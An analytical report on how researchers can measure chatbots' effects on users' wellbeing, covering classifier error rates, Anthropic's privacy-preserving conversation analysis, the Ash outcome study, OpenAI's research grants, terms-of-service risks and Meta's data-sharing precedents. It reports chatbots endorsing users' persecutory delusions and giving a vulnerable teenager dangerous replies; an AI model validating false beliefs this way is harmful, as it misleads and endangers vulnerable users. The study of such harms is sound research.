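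Trends are just as unreliable. If OpenAI improved the classifier in the first example so that it wrongly flagged 0.05% of people instead of 0.1%, the reported share would fall from 0.15% to about 0.10%. ChatGPT would seem to have a third fewer suicidal users, even though its users had not changed.

The classifier can still be useful. Two false alarms for every real case may be acceptable when it is used to decide when ChatGPT should mention a crisis line, but they are a much bigger problem when it is used to count people.

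### How Anthropic analyses chats without people reading them

Anthropic has published more detail about its methods. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that could "disempower" people, meaning lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

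The researchers used Clio, a tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy. The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of distortion: of beliefs, of value judgments and of actions. It also rated four risk factors, including how vulnerable the user seemed and how attached to the chatbot. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, counted as severe distortion of beliefs.
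3. Opus wrote a structured description of what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers, and sorted them into groups. A language model then summarised each group, adding illustrative phrases but no long quotations.

The researchers could then read the summaries instead of the chats. To study how Claude might distort people's beliefs, they worked from 132 summaries covering 7,200 conversations. One summary describes Claude using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to endorse users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

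About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The rates varied a lot by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that among 100 million chatbot conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. That is 0.076% of conversations, but the share of users could be higher. If everyone had ten conversations a week, the share of users with at least one such conversation could range from 0.076%, if all ten of their conversations were affected, to 0.76%, if only one was. OpenAI's percentages are shares of users, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, which are shares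 of conversations.

The researchers compared the models' judgments with human ones. The first screen kept almost 90% of conversations with any moderate or severe rating, and more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. The second test is lenient, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". It is therefore weak evidence that Opus rates severe cases accurately, and those are the cases that attract attention.

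AI companies analyze chats automatically, but people at these companies also read some of them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that may alert a person the user has chosen, after automated systems and trained reviewers have detected a possible problem. But human reading doesn't scale well. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

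### What a count of conversations leaves out

For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could look only at single conversations. They could see that Claude had endorsed a conspiracy theory, but not whether the user still believed it a week later, so they mostly report the "potential" for harm.

They did look for signs of actual harm within conversations, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found that distorted beliefs had affected people in 0.048% of conversations, and that distorted actions had done so in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably minimums, because many people would never return to tell Claude that its advice had gone badly. That reasoning holds only if false positives are very rare, since wrongly flagging one conversation in 2,000 would be enough to produce the whole 0.048%.

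The study also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. Claude may have got worse, different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters. Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. People seem to like some of the replies that could harm them, which is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of wellbeing.

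A falling count can be equally misleading. Suppose ChatGPT starts giving a hotline number whenever someone mentions suicide. Some users may get help, and others may stop mentioning it to ChatGPT. Both would lower OpenAI's count, but only the first would be an improvement. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to follow the same users over time and ask them how they are doing.

Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic's researchers published their full instructions to the models, so anyone can try them on donated chats. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words from Allan Brooks's delusional episode, with Brooks's permission. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

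This is useful evidence about one person, but it can't show how often such episodes happen. To measure that, outsiders would need to draw their own sample from the company's logs, have people check it and test whether a different definition changed the result. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this with the 1.5 million conversations, or find out what happened to the people who had them.

### The Ash study

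One smaller company, Slingshot AI, did ask its users how they were. It makes Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and offers users a short questionnaire in the app every two weeks. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) linked the answers of 1,284 new users to records of how much they had used Ash. Outcome studies of deployed chatbots like this one are unusual.

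After four weeks, average life satisfaction had risen from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10 and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. People also left home on 5.1 days a week, up from 4.8. The gains ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers checked for one possible harm, an inflated sense of having special abilities, and found no change.

The main weakness is that the study included only people who answered both at the start and at week 4. If those who got worse tended to delete the app, the reported average gain is too high. Participants were also not typical, since they used Ash more than a random sample of its users did. The median participant had it open for about 84 minutes a day, although this may include some idle time.

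The study also had no comparison group, so some of the gain might have happened without Ash. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

People who used Ash on more days improved slightly more, whereas the heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT trial fared worse. Neither study randomised how much people used the chatbot, so regular use of Ash may help people, or people who find it helpful may use it more. The researchers suggest that encouraging regular use may help users, a conclusion that also suits the commercial interests of a company selling an app. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot, the lead author received a stipend from it, and the fourth disclosed compensation or funding from several organisations, including Slingshot and OpenAI.

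Still, the study shows that a company can ask users about their wellbeing inside its product and link the answers to how they use it. Slingshot could address the study's weaknesses with standard methods. It could email the questionnaire to people who had stopped using the app, and make a randomly chosen group wait a month before starting.

### OpenAI's grants

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered outside researchers up to $2 million. They had 18 days to apply, and OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications. Grants were capped at $100,000, so the full $2 million would cover 20 projects at the maximum, or 100 at an average of $20,000.

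OpenAI wanted datasets, tests and scoring guides, as well as practical findings such as the slang people use for mental health problems, which its classifiers might miss. Such work could make chatbots safer, but most of it doesn't involve following users over time. In January 2026 the company said it had notified the successful applicants, but it does not appear to have published their names.

A second programme suits outcome studies better. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (September 2026) offered $5 million for research on people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. Its stated subjects include how different patterns of AI use relate to teenagers' development. The money comes from OpenAI's business, not from the OpenAI Foundation.

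A panel of internal experts and advisers chooses the projects. It considers how well a project complements OpenAI's own research and whether the project's results could be trusted even if they made AI companies look bad. It may give preference to research involving ChatGPT. Researchers must send OpenAI an update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report when they finish. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but does not require it.

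SmarterArticles, a commentary blog, points out that having no duty to publish is different from having a guaranteed right to publish. Researchers who get an unwelcome result need that right in writing. OpenAI may require them to sign a grant agreement, but its public terms don't include one. The blog also criticises OpenAI for not requiring researchers to register a study's main outcome in advance. Both criticisms are fair, and OpenAI could address them by adding a few sentences to its terms.

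The blog also argues, less convincingly, that researchers who hear back in mid-November and report by March have time only for something like a survey or some interviews. The March report is only an update, and applicants propose their own completion dates, so a two-year study could qualify. However, the early update creates a risk that OpenAI may learn of a worrying result long before the public does.

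OpenAI was due to notify the successful applicants by 13 November but, as with the first programme, does not appear to have named them. Neither call for applications offers usage data. The teen programme asks applicants to show that they can reach the people they want to study, so a team with $1 million would still have to persuade each teenager, and often their parents, to share their chats.

In November 2026 OpenAI also pledged $2 million for research organised by the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. The money supports tools for measuring how AI affects children, which the field badly needs. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the research teams keep control of their conclusions, and the findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. These are important protections, and OpenAI could have promised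 the same to the researchers in its teen programme.

### The charge of "grantwashing"

J. Nathan Matias and Avriel Epps, who study technology's effects on people, criticised the first programme in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (2025), two weeks after OpenAI announced it. They define grantwashing as a company giving small sums to research while withholding what the research needs to succeed.

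They compare OpenAI's offer of $5,000 to $100,000 per project with the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024, which was $642,918. They argue that underfunded studies inevitably produce inconclusive results, and that the apparent scientific doubt helps companies avoid liability.

Their second objection is that OpenAI does not share the data that would help researchers most, its records of how people use ChatGPT. They also worry that people will distrust researchers funded by technology companies. In their own research, bereaved families who blamed technology companies refused to talk to scientists who took those companies' money.

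Matias and Epps cite Meta as a precedent. In 2019, Meta announced grants of $50,000 each to six scientists studying safety and wellbeing on Instagram. According to a Washington, DC court ruling that Matias and Epps cite, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing the company's own researchers to change their work to limit its liability. This is a good reason to judge a company by more than its grants, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done the same.

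The best case for the grants is that much of the work would not happen without them. More than 1,000 applications in under three weeks suggest that many researchers want to study the subject and need money, though some might have found other funding. Even SmarterArticles, which criticises the teen programme, accepts that nobody would call this field over-funded. A careful study paid for by OpenAI is better than no study if the researchers can publish whatever they find.

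Matias and Epps also go too far in saying that small studies are bound to be inconclusive. Guingrich and Graziano paid each participant in their Replika trial $110. A team that spent half of a $100,000 grant on payments of that size could recruit about 450 people and detect an average difference of roughly 0.26 standard deviations between two groups. With half of a $1 million grant, it could recruit about 4,500 people and detect a difference of roughly 0.08 standard deviations. Both trials would be among the most informative in the field.

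Their objection about data is much stronger. A study of rare events such as psychiatric emergencies might need 78,000 people in each group, which no grant of this size could pay for. Only the company has records on that scale. The teen programme largely resolves the complaint about money, since its largest grants exceed the institute's median, but it doesn't improve access to data.

Matias and Epps want AI companies to spend 3% to 5% of their annual research budgets on independent safety research. They take the figure from the Human Genome Project, which set aside that share of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. More funding that companies don't control would remove some doubts about whether the research can be trusted, but researchers would still need access to the chat logs.

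### What outsiders can get

OpenAI has a programme called Signals that regularly publishes some data on how people use ChatGPT, but only in aggregate. For example, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers growth by country and by users' inferred age and gender. Economists can use such figures to study the spread of AI, but psychologists can't use them to find out whether the heaviest users in January were lonelier by June.

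OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers programme gives participants free use of the company's models, which may help them analyse chats they already have. *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the programme was to start with 10,000 participants.

Chakarian (2026) wrote in October, in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, that OpenAI had also released its first report on teen use. As with the estimates of distress, OpenAI decides which figures to publish and when.

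Regulators and courts can demand more, but two such orders in 2025 gave researchers no data. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to provide statistics on minors' sensitive conversations, as SmarterArticles notes. Two months later, a court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other organisations suing it. OpenAI objected in a letter, quoted by Willison (2025), that it knew of no court ordering "wholesale production of personal information at this scale".

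OpenAI argued publicly that the newspaper's demand would expose highly personal conversations of people with no connection to the lawsuit. This is a serious objection to handing over chats in bulk, whether to newspapers or to researchers. It is a much weaker objection to letting outsiders query data that stay with the company. Anthropic's researchers learned a good deal from 1.5 million conversations by working from ratings and summaries. An outside team could write the questions for a similar analysis, and the company could return only the totals.

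## Terms of service and the legal risk to researchers

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Their project, the Ad Observatory, depended on volunteers who installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that copied the adverts they saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing them. A similar tool could copy people's chats without a chatbot company's help, but chatbot companies, like Facebook, have rules against it.

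### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

A Facebook director gave the company's reasons in a post, *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (Clark, 2021). He wrote that the extension broke Facebook's terms by scraping (collecting data from a website automatically), that it also gathered information about people who had never installed it, and that the researchers had at one time put their data in a public database. Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the tool, and that October it gave them 45 days to stop.

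Facebook had also offered the researchers its own data on how advertisers targeted people around the 2020 election, but they declined it. The Verge's *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (2021) explains that they had shown that Facebook sometimes failed to label political adverts. A dataset built from Facebook's own labels could have missed those adverts, so the researchers had a good reason to want independent data.

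According to a statement quoted in Flux (2021), the shutdown also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who had been getting Facebook data through the project, some of them studying vaccine misinformation. Laura Edelson, one of the NYU researchers, said that Facebook acted hours after her team told the company they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. The timing may have been a coincidence, since the dispute was already a year old.

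Facebook had some reason to worry about privacy. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic's app that collected data about users' friends without their consent. Facebook cited the resulting $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when it shut out the NYU team, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook’s excuses for shutting down research ring hollow* (2021). But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had audited the extension and rejected Facebook's privacy claims.

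The FTC rejected the legal argument within days. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) wrote that the settlement allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. By then, Facebook had acknowledged that the settlement did not require the shutdown. The day after Levine's letter, *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (Office of Senator Warner, 2021) asked why the company had not contacted the FTC first.

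This was embarrassing for Facebook, but it gave the researchers no right to continue. Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, had told Facebook that it could allow the research but did not say it had to. He added that it was not the agency's role to resolve disputes between Facebook and third parties.

### X's lawsuit against its critics

X, formerly Twitter, went further and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023, accusing the nonprofit of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X also claimed that CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping posts for research.

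A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). Civil liberties groups had argued that companies should not be able to recover damages for criticism by suing for breach of contract (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*). X appealed, but no ruling appears to have revived the case.

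The dismissal is reassuring, but other courts don't have to follow it, and even a successful defence can be ruinous. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) describes X's dispute with another critic, the watchdog Media Matters for America. In December 2025 an appeals court overturned an order that had blocked X from pursuing cases in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars, which few university research teams could afford.

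### What users of ChatGPT and Claude agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, set the rules for ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set those for Claude. They took effect on 8 October 2025 and still had that date in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Consumer Terms* (2026).

| Subject | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Automated collection | Users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | No scraping, and no access "through a bot, script, or otherwise" without permission |
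| Sharing an account | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Registration details | Must be "accurate and complete" | Must be "correct, current, and complete" |
| Minimum age | Usually 13, with a parent's permission until 18 | 18, or higher where local law requires it |
| Reverse engineering | Forbidden unless the law protects it | Forbidden unless the law protects it |
| Bypassing protective measures | Forbidden | Forbidden |

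Both companies let customers automate their use of the models through a programming interface, or API, under separate terms. Researchers can therefore lawfully test the models on a large scale, but the API doesn't give them access to the chatbot the public uses.

Neither company plainly forbids publishing research, but some of their rules could worry a cautious lawyer. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research publications "related to the OpenAI API" but doesn't mention research on ChatGPT users. It also asks people who post their chats on social media to put their own name on them and leave out anything that "may offend others". A paper that quotes an anonymous donor's conversation about suicide couldn't meet either condition. The policy is probably just out of date, since it still contains sample wording about GPT-3, but it forms part of the contract under OpenAI's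 *Europe Terms of Use*.

Anthropic forbids any use of Claude that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". A study showing that Claude made people lonelier would hurt Anthropic's reputation. The rule covers how people use Claude, not what they publish, and Anthropic does not appear to have invoked it against a researcher. Anthropic could remove the doubt about whether the rule applies to such studies by adding an exception for research.

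European users of ChatGPT have somewhat better protection. OpenAI promises to act "reasonably and objectively" when it closes their accounts, and says it will normally try to warn them so they can export their data. Either side can take a dispute to the user's local courts. In the United States, most disputes go to private arbitration, but OpenAI can still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services.

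### Gemini, Character.AI and Replika

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of six chatbots, including Gemini, as they stood on 6 November 2025. All six companies restricted what users could type and what they could do with the replies, and users who broke the rules risked losing their accounts. Google's general terms apply to Gemini, and the same account covers Google's other services, so people who lost it over a study might lose their email as well as their chats. The May 2024 version of Google's general terms also prohibited fake accounts and some kinds of automated access.

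Character.AI's terms are dated 27 August 2025 and still had that date in October 2026 (ConductAtlas, *Character.AI Terms of Service*). Terms.Law (2026), an automated review that quotes the main clauses, notes that the company can close an account for any reason, without warning, and delete everything in it. In a year-long study, researchers should therefore collect participants' chats at every survey instead of waiting until the end. The company's guidelines also prohibit attempts to "hack, reverse engineer, or bypass security and safety systems", according to ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Community Guidelines* (2026).

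Character.AI's terms allow people to register from the age of 13, or 16 in the UK and the European Economic Area. But since November 2025 the company has barred under-18s from open-ended chat with its characters. Replika is for adults, according to its *Privacy Policy*.

These age limits make it harder to study teenagers who use the products anyway. A 16-year-old who tells researchers about using Replika is admitting to breaking its rules, and may lose the account if the company finds out. A study run with the company's help would probably miss these teenagers. Independent researchers could reach them, but would have to keep their identities from the company.

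### Contract, computer misuse and copyright

Breaking a company's terms is normally a breach of contract, not a crime. The company can close the account, and it can sue if it can show a loss. A contract generally binds only the people who accept it, so researchers who only receive a participant's exported chats are in a stronger position than those who open accounts to collect data. Both companies also have indemnity clauses, which make users cover some of the company's losses and legal costs. OpenAI applies its clause only to businesses and organisations, which may include universities.

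Computer misuse laws are more frightening because they can carry criminal penalties. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination, and a federal judge ruled that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the Act. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their access merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. Researchers would have a weaker defence if they broke into other people's accounts or got round a technical block. Researchers outside the United States also need to check their own country's law, which may be stricter.

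Copyright is less of a problem for studies of users. OpenAI and Anthropic give users whatever rights the companies have in the chatbot's replies, and users keep their rights in what they type. A user who donates a conversation can therefore usually let researchers copy it, although it may contain an article or story that someone else wrote.

American copyright law also prohibits breaking digital locks on protected works. Researchers who test AI models for bias and other flaws asked for an exemption from this rule, but the US Copyright Office turned them down in October 2024. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their services. An exemption from copyright law would not have stopped a company from closing researchers' accounts.

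### Which studies carry the most risk

Surveying users and asking them for their exported chats is usually the safest design. Participants download their chats with a feature the company provides, and the company treats the chats as the participants' to share. Consent and privacy law still apply, but the terms of service are unlikely to be a serious obstacle. The screenshots that Replika users took for Guingrich and Graziano's trial were similarly low-risk because people took them by hand.

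Some apparently harmless shortcuts break the rules. Researchers shouldn't ask for participants' passwords to download their chats, because OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid users to share their login details. They also shouldn't register a hundred accounts and hand them out for a trial. It is safer to have participants open their own accounts and to reimburse them for any subscription.

The legal status of browser tools that capture chats is less certain. The extension that Zhang and colleagues used for Character.AI copied only participants' own chats, so there is a good argument that it harmed nobody. But on ChatGPT the same tool would seem to "programmatically extract" output, and OpenAI's ban on this makes no exception for people who copy their own conversations. Facebook's dispute with NYU shows that volunteers' consent may not satisfy a company. A company can also stop such a tool without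 legal action, by changing the layout of its website.

Automated test accounts that pose as teenagers carry the most risk, because they may combine false registration details, bots and attempts to get past safety measures. Journalists have done simpler versions by hand. Futurism used Character.AI accounts registered to 14-, 16- and 17-year-olds to check which characters the company had blocked for minors. Fortune (2025) describes an investigation in which an adult reporter told a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child, and the chatbot kept flirting with her. Character.AI later removed it and others the reporters had flagged.

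Such tests are in the public interest, and nobody could ethically use a real child for them. But they don't measure how chatbots affect users, so the terms of service are a bigger problem for researchers who test chatbots than for those who study users, unless the chatbot has no export feature.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Software companies have long made such promises to security researchers who look for flaws and report them privately. In 2023 leading AI companies told the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Nearly a year later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that few had kept this commitment, and that leading companies' terms prohibited research on safety and trustworthiness. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking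 for a safe harbour.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies voluntarily make two commitments: a legal one not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical one not to close those researchers' accounts for that work. Researchers need both because an account ban can end a project even if the company never sues. The main objection is that people with bad motives could claim to be researchers. Companies could address this by reviewing applications in advance or hearing appeals after a ban, though the process would be fairer if someone outside the company ran it.

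Progress has been slow. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on 100 indicators, including one on safe harbours. That indicator measures whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators, so a high score would not necessarily mean that researchers are safe.

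In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. It builds on a 2022 version for ordinary software, which many companies have adopted. OpenAI runs a programme for reporting vulnerabilities and subsidises some researchers' use of its API. But as of December 2026, no major chatbot company appears to have promised to protect independent outcome studies.

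Even a generous safe harbour for testing models wouldn't give researchers any user data. It would let them send a chatbot difficult messages without fear of a ban or a lawsuit, but it wouldn't require the company to share its chat logs.

The usual disclosure rules also fit outcome studies badly. Researchers who find a prompt that makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions should sensibly tell the company first and give it time to fix the problem. But if they find that a year of heavy use makes people lonelier, there may be no quick fix, and a duty to wait would mainly delay publication. A safe harbour for outcome studies would need to let participants copy their own chats with a browser tool, protect participants' accounts as well as researchers', and leave researchers free to publish.

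### Evidence from lawsuits

Court cases have made public some facts about chatbot use that no researcher could have found out by asking. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, who had found the chats on his phone, sued OpenAI that August.

According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, and the weekly count of flagged messages rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. If these figures are right, OpenAI had a week-by-week record of a user's apparent decline, which is the kind of data an outcome study needs.

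OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The company also argued that he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and bypassing its safety measures. Both sides' counts could be accurate, because each chose what to count. OpenAI gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public can't read the quoted messages in context.

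Even the complete transcripts would describe only one person. They could show that ChatGPT gave a vulnerable boy dangerous replies, which matters a great deal in deciding who was responsible, but they couldn't show how many people in a similar state got help because ChatGPT suggested it. Lawsuits also start from a death or some other serious harm, so they provide almost no evidence about users who were fine.

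The New York Times case involved far more people. The newspaper and other publishers accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright, and they wanted ChatGPT logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. The court ordered OpenAI to produce a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The case showed that OpenAI could draw and anonymise a sample of this size, and that a court could make it do so despite its privacy objections.

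The sample would interest researchers, but only the parties' lawyers and their experts may examine it. If 0.05% of the conversations involved suicidal thoughts, for example, the sample would contain 10,000 such conversations, enough to check OpenAI's classifiers. It still couldn't support an outcome study, because nobody asked these users how they were feeling, and researchers can't ask them now that the identifying details have been removed.

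## Voluntary data access at Facebook and Instagram

Social media researchers have spent years trying to get the kind of data that chatbot companies now hold. Since 2018 Facebook (whose parent company became Meta in 2021) has made three large agreements to give academics user data, none of them required by a court or regulator. The most recent, on the wellbeing of young Instagram users, is the closest precedent for a study of how a chatbot affects its users.

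### Social Science One

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced Social Science One in April 2018, a few weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Facebook didn't want outsiders searching freely through its data, and academics didn't want Facebook to choose the researchers or approve their papers. To end this standoff, King and Persily planned a small commission of academics who would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data Facebook had, and give up the right to publish from it. Other researchers would then apply, independent reviewers would judge the applications, and Facebook would have no veto over the papers. Charitable foundations would pay for the research.

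This was a good answer to who should pick the researchers, but Facebook still had to deliver the data. King and Persily had expected that to take about two months, but it took 20. By August 2019 the foundations were threatening to pull out. When the full dataset arrived in February 2020, researchers with approved projects had waited most of a year.

The dataset contained the number of people who had viewed, clicked on or shared each of about 38 million web links, broken down by country, month, age group and gender. According to an August 2026 copy of Meta's research catalogue kept by GESIS, a German social science institute, the dataset now runs from January 2017 to October 2022 and still covers only links that people shared publicly more than 100 times. It has no records of individuals, so nobody can use it to find out whether heavy users became lonelier.

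### What the added noise does

Facebook protected its users with differential privacy. It added a random number to each count so that someone reading the data could hardly tell whether it included any one person's click.

If the random numbers have a standard deviation of 40 clicks, a link with 20 real clicks might appear in the data with 70, or with −30. A link with 100,000 clicks would barely change. The errors also tend to cancel out when researchers add up the clicks on many links. For 100 links with 20 clicks each, the true total is 2,000, and the noise in that total has a standard deviation of 40 × √100 = 400, or 4 clicks per link.

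Noise also makes relationships look weaker than they are. If researchers use the noisy counts to predict something else, the slope they find will be roughly

true slope × *V* / (*V* + *σ*²)

where *V* is the variance of the true counts and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. If the true counts also have a standard deviation of 40, the slope comes out at half its real size. Facebook published how much noise it had added, so researchers could correct for this by doubling the slope. But doubling it also magnifies the uncertainty, and they would need about twice as many links to get the same precision as before.

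Noise therefore has little effect on research on popular links and large groups, but it makes research on small groups much less reliable. This would be a serious drawback in a study of chatbots, because the most worrying harms may affect few people.

A worse problem emerged in 2021, when Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the data didn't match Facebook's own report on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then admitted that it had left out the roughly half of its US users whose political leanings it couldn't infer. These people probably read less political news than the rest. If, for example, political links made up 4% of their clicks and 20% of everyone else's, and both halves clicked equally often, the dataset would show 20% when the true figure was 12%.

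Researchers knew how much noise there was and could correct for it, but they didn't know that users were missing from the data. Giglietto found this out only by comparing the data with a second source. Researchers who get an extract of a chatbot company's logs won't be able to tell whether users are missing either, unless they can check it against another source, such as conversations donated by some of the same users.

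### The 2020 election studies

Facebook's next agreement let academics study individual users and change what those users saw. In 2020 Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who both chaired committees at Social Science One, put together a team of 17 outside academics. The team worked with Facebook's researchers to study the effects of Facebook and Instagram during that year's US presidential election.

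The academics took no money from Facebook, though Facebook paid for the data collection. The team registered its plans in advance, and the outside academics who led each paper had the final say over the analysis and the text. Facebook could object only on legal or privacy grounds. But its employees handled the raw data, and the academics could not see individual users' records directly.

In three experiments, each with more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users, the team changed people's feeds for three months:

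- **Newest posts first.** One group saw posts in order of time instead of in the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. These people spent less time on Facebook and saw roughly two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content.
- **No reshared posts.** Another group saw no posts that friends had passed on from someone else. They saw much less political news and ended up knowing less about current events.
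- **Fewer like-minded sources.** The third group saw about a third less from people and pages that shared their politics.

None of these changes detectably affected how polarised people were. The experiments were large enough for this null result to be informative, but they changed only the participants' feeds, not their friends' feeds. If everyone on Facebook had seen the newest posts first, people might have written different posts, and experiments of this kind could not have detected the effect of that change.

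The partnership also produced an outcome study. Its researchers paid some people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election and others for only one week, then compared the two groups' happiness, depression and anxiety. The paper came out in April 2025 with 27 authors, eight of them from Meta, and its participants included 19,857 Facebook users, according to Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025). People who stayed off Facebook for longer felt better by 0.06 standard deviations, and the difference for Instagram was 0.04.

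Reason argues that this is little evidence of harm. The average effect was small, but a small average can hide serious harm to a few per cent of users. By the formula used earlier for the OpenAI and MIT trial, detecting an effect of 0.06 takes about 4,400 people per group, far more than any independent chatbot trial has recruited.

Researchers could copy this design to compare using a chatbot with not using one, which the OpenAI and MIT trial did not do. They could pay regular ChatGPT users to stop for six weeks. They wouldn't need OpenAI's permission, but its help would make it much easier to recruit thousands of people and check that they had stopped.

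### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an independent observer inside the project. In *Science* in July 2023, alongside the first papers, he wrote that he thought the research was rigorous and trustworthy but shouldn't be a model for future work with companies, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta had set much of the agenda, and its staff knew what data existed, while the academics often didn't know what to ask for.

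I think Wagner was right on both points. Having the final say over a paper matters a great deal, and neither OpenAI and MIT paper states that the outside authors had it. But researchers can't notice that half the users are missing if they can't look at the raw data. And if Meta had decided in 2021 to stop working with academics, nothing in the agreement would have let anyone repeat the studies at the next election.

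### An emergency in the middle of an experiment

The feed experiments ran from late September to late December 2020. In early November, about halfway through, Facebook began making emergency changes to its algorithm, 63 in all, to slow the spread of false claims about election fraud.

In September 2024 *Science* published a critique by Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues of the newest-posts-first experiment. They calculated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds had fallen by at least 24% after the emergency changes. The comparison group, which kept the ordinary algorithm, had therefore seen less misinformation than that algorithm usually showed. A reader of the original paper could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from untrustworthy content, when the emergency changes might partly explain the result.

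The researchers stood by their results and replied that they had already cautioned in their paper that the findings might have been different at another time or with a different algorithm.

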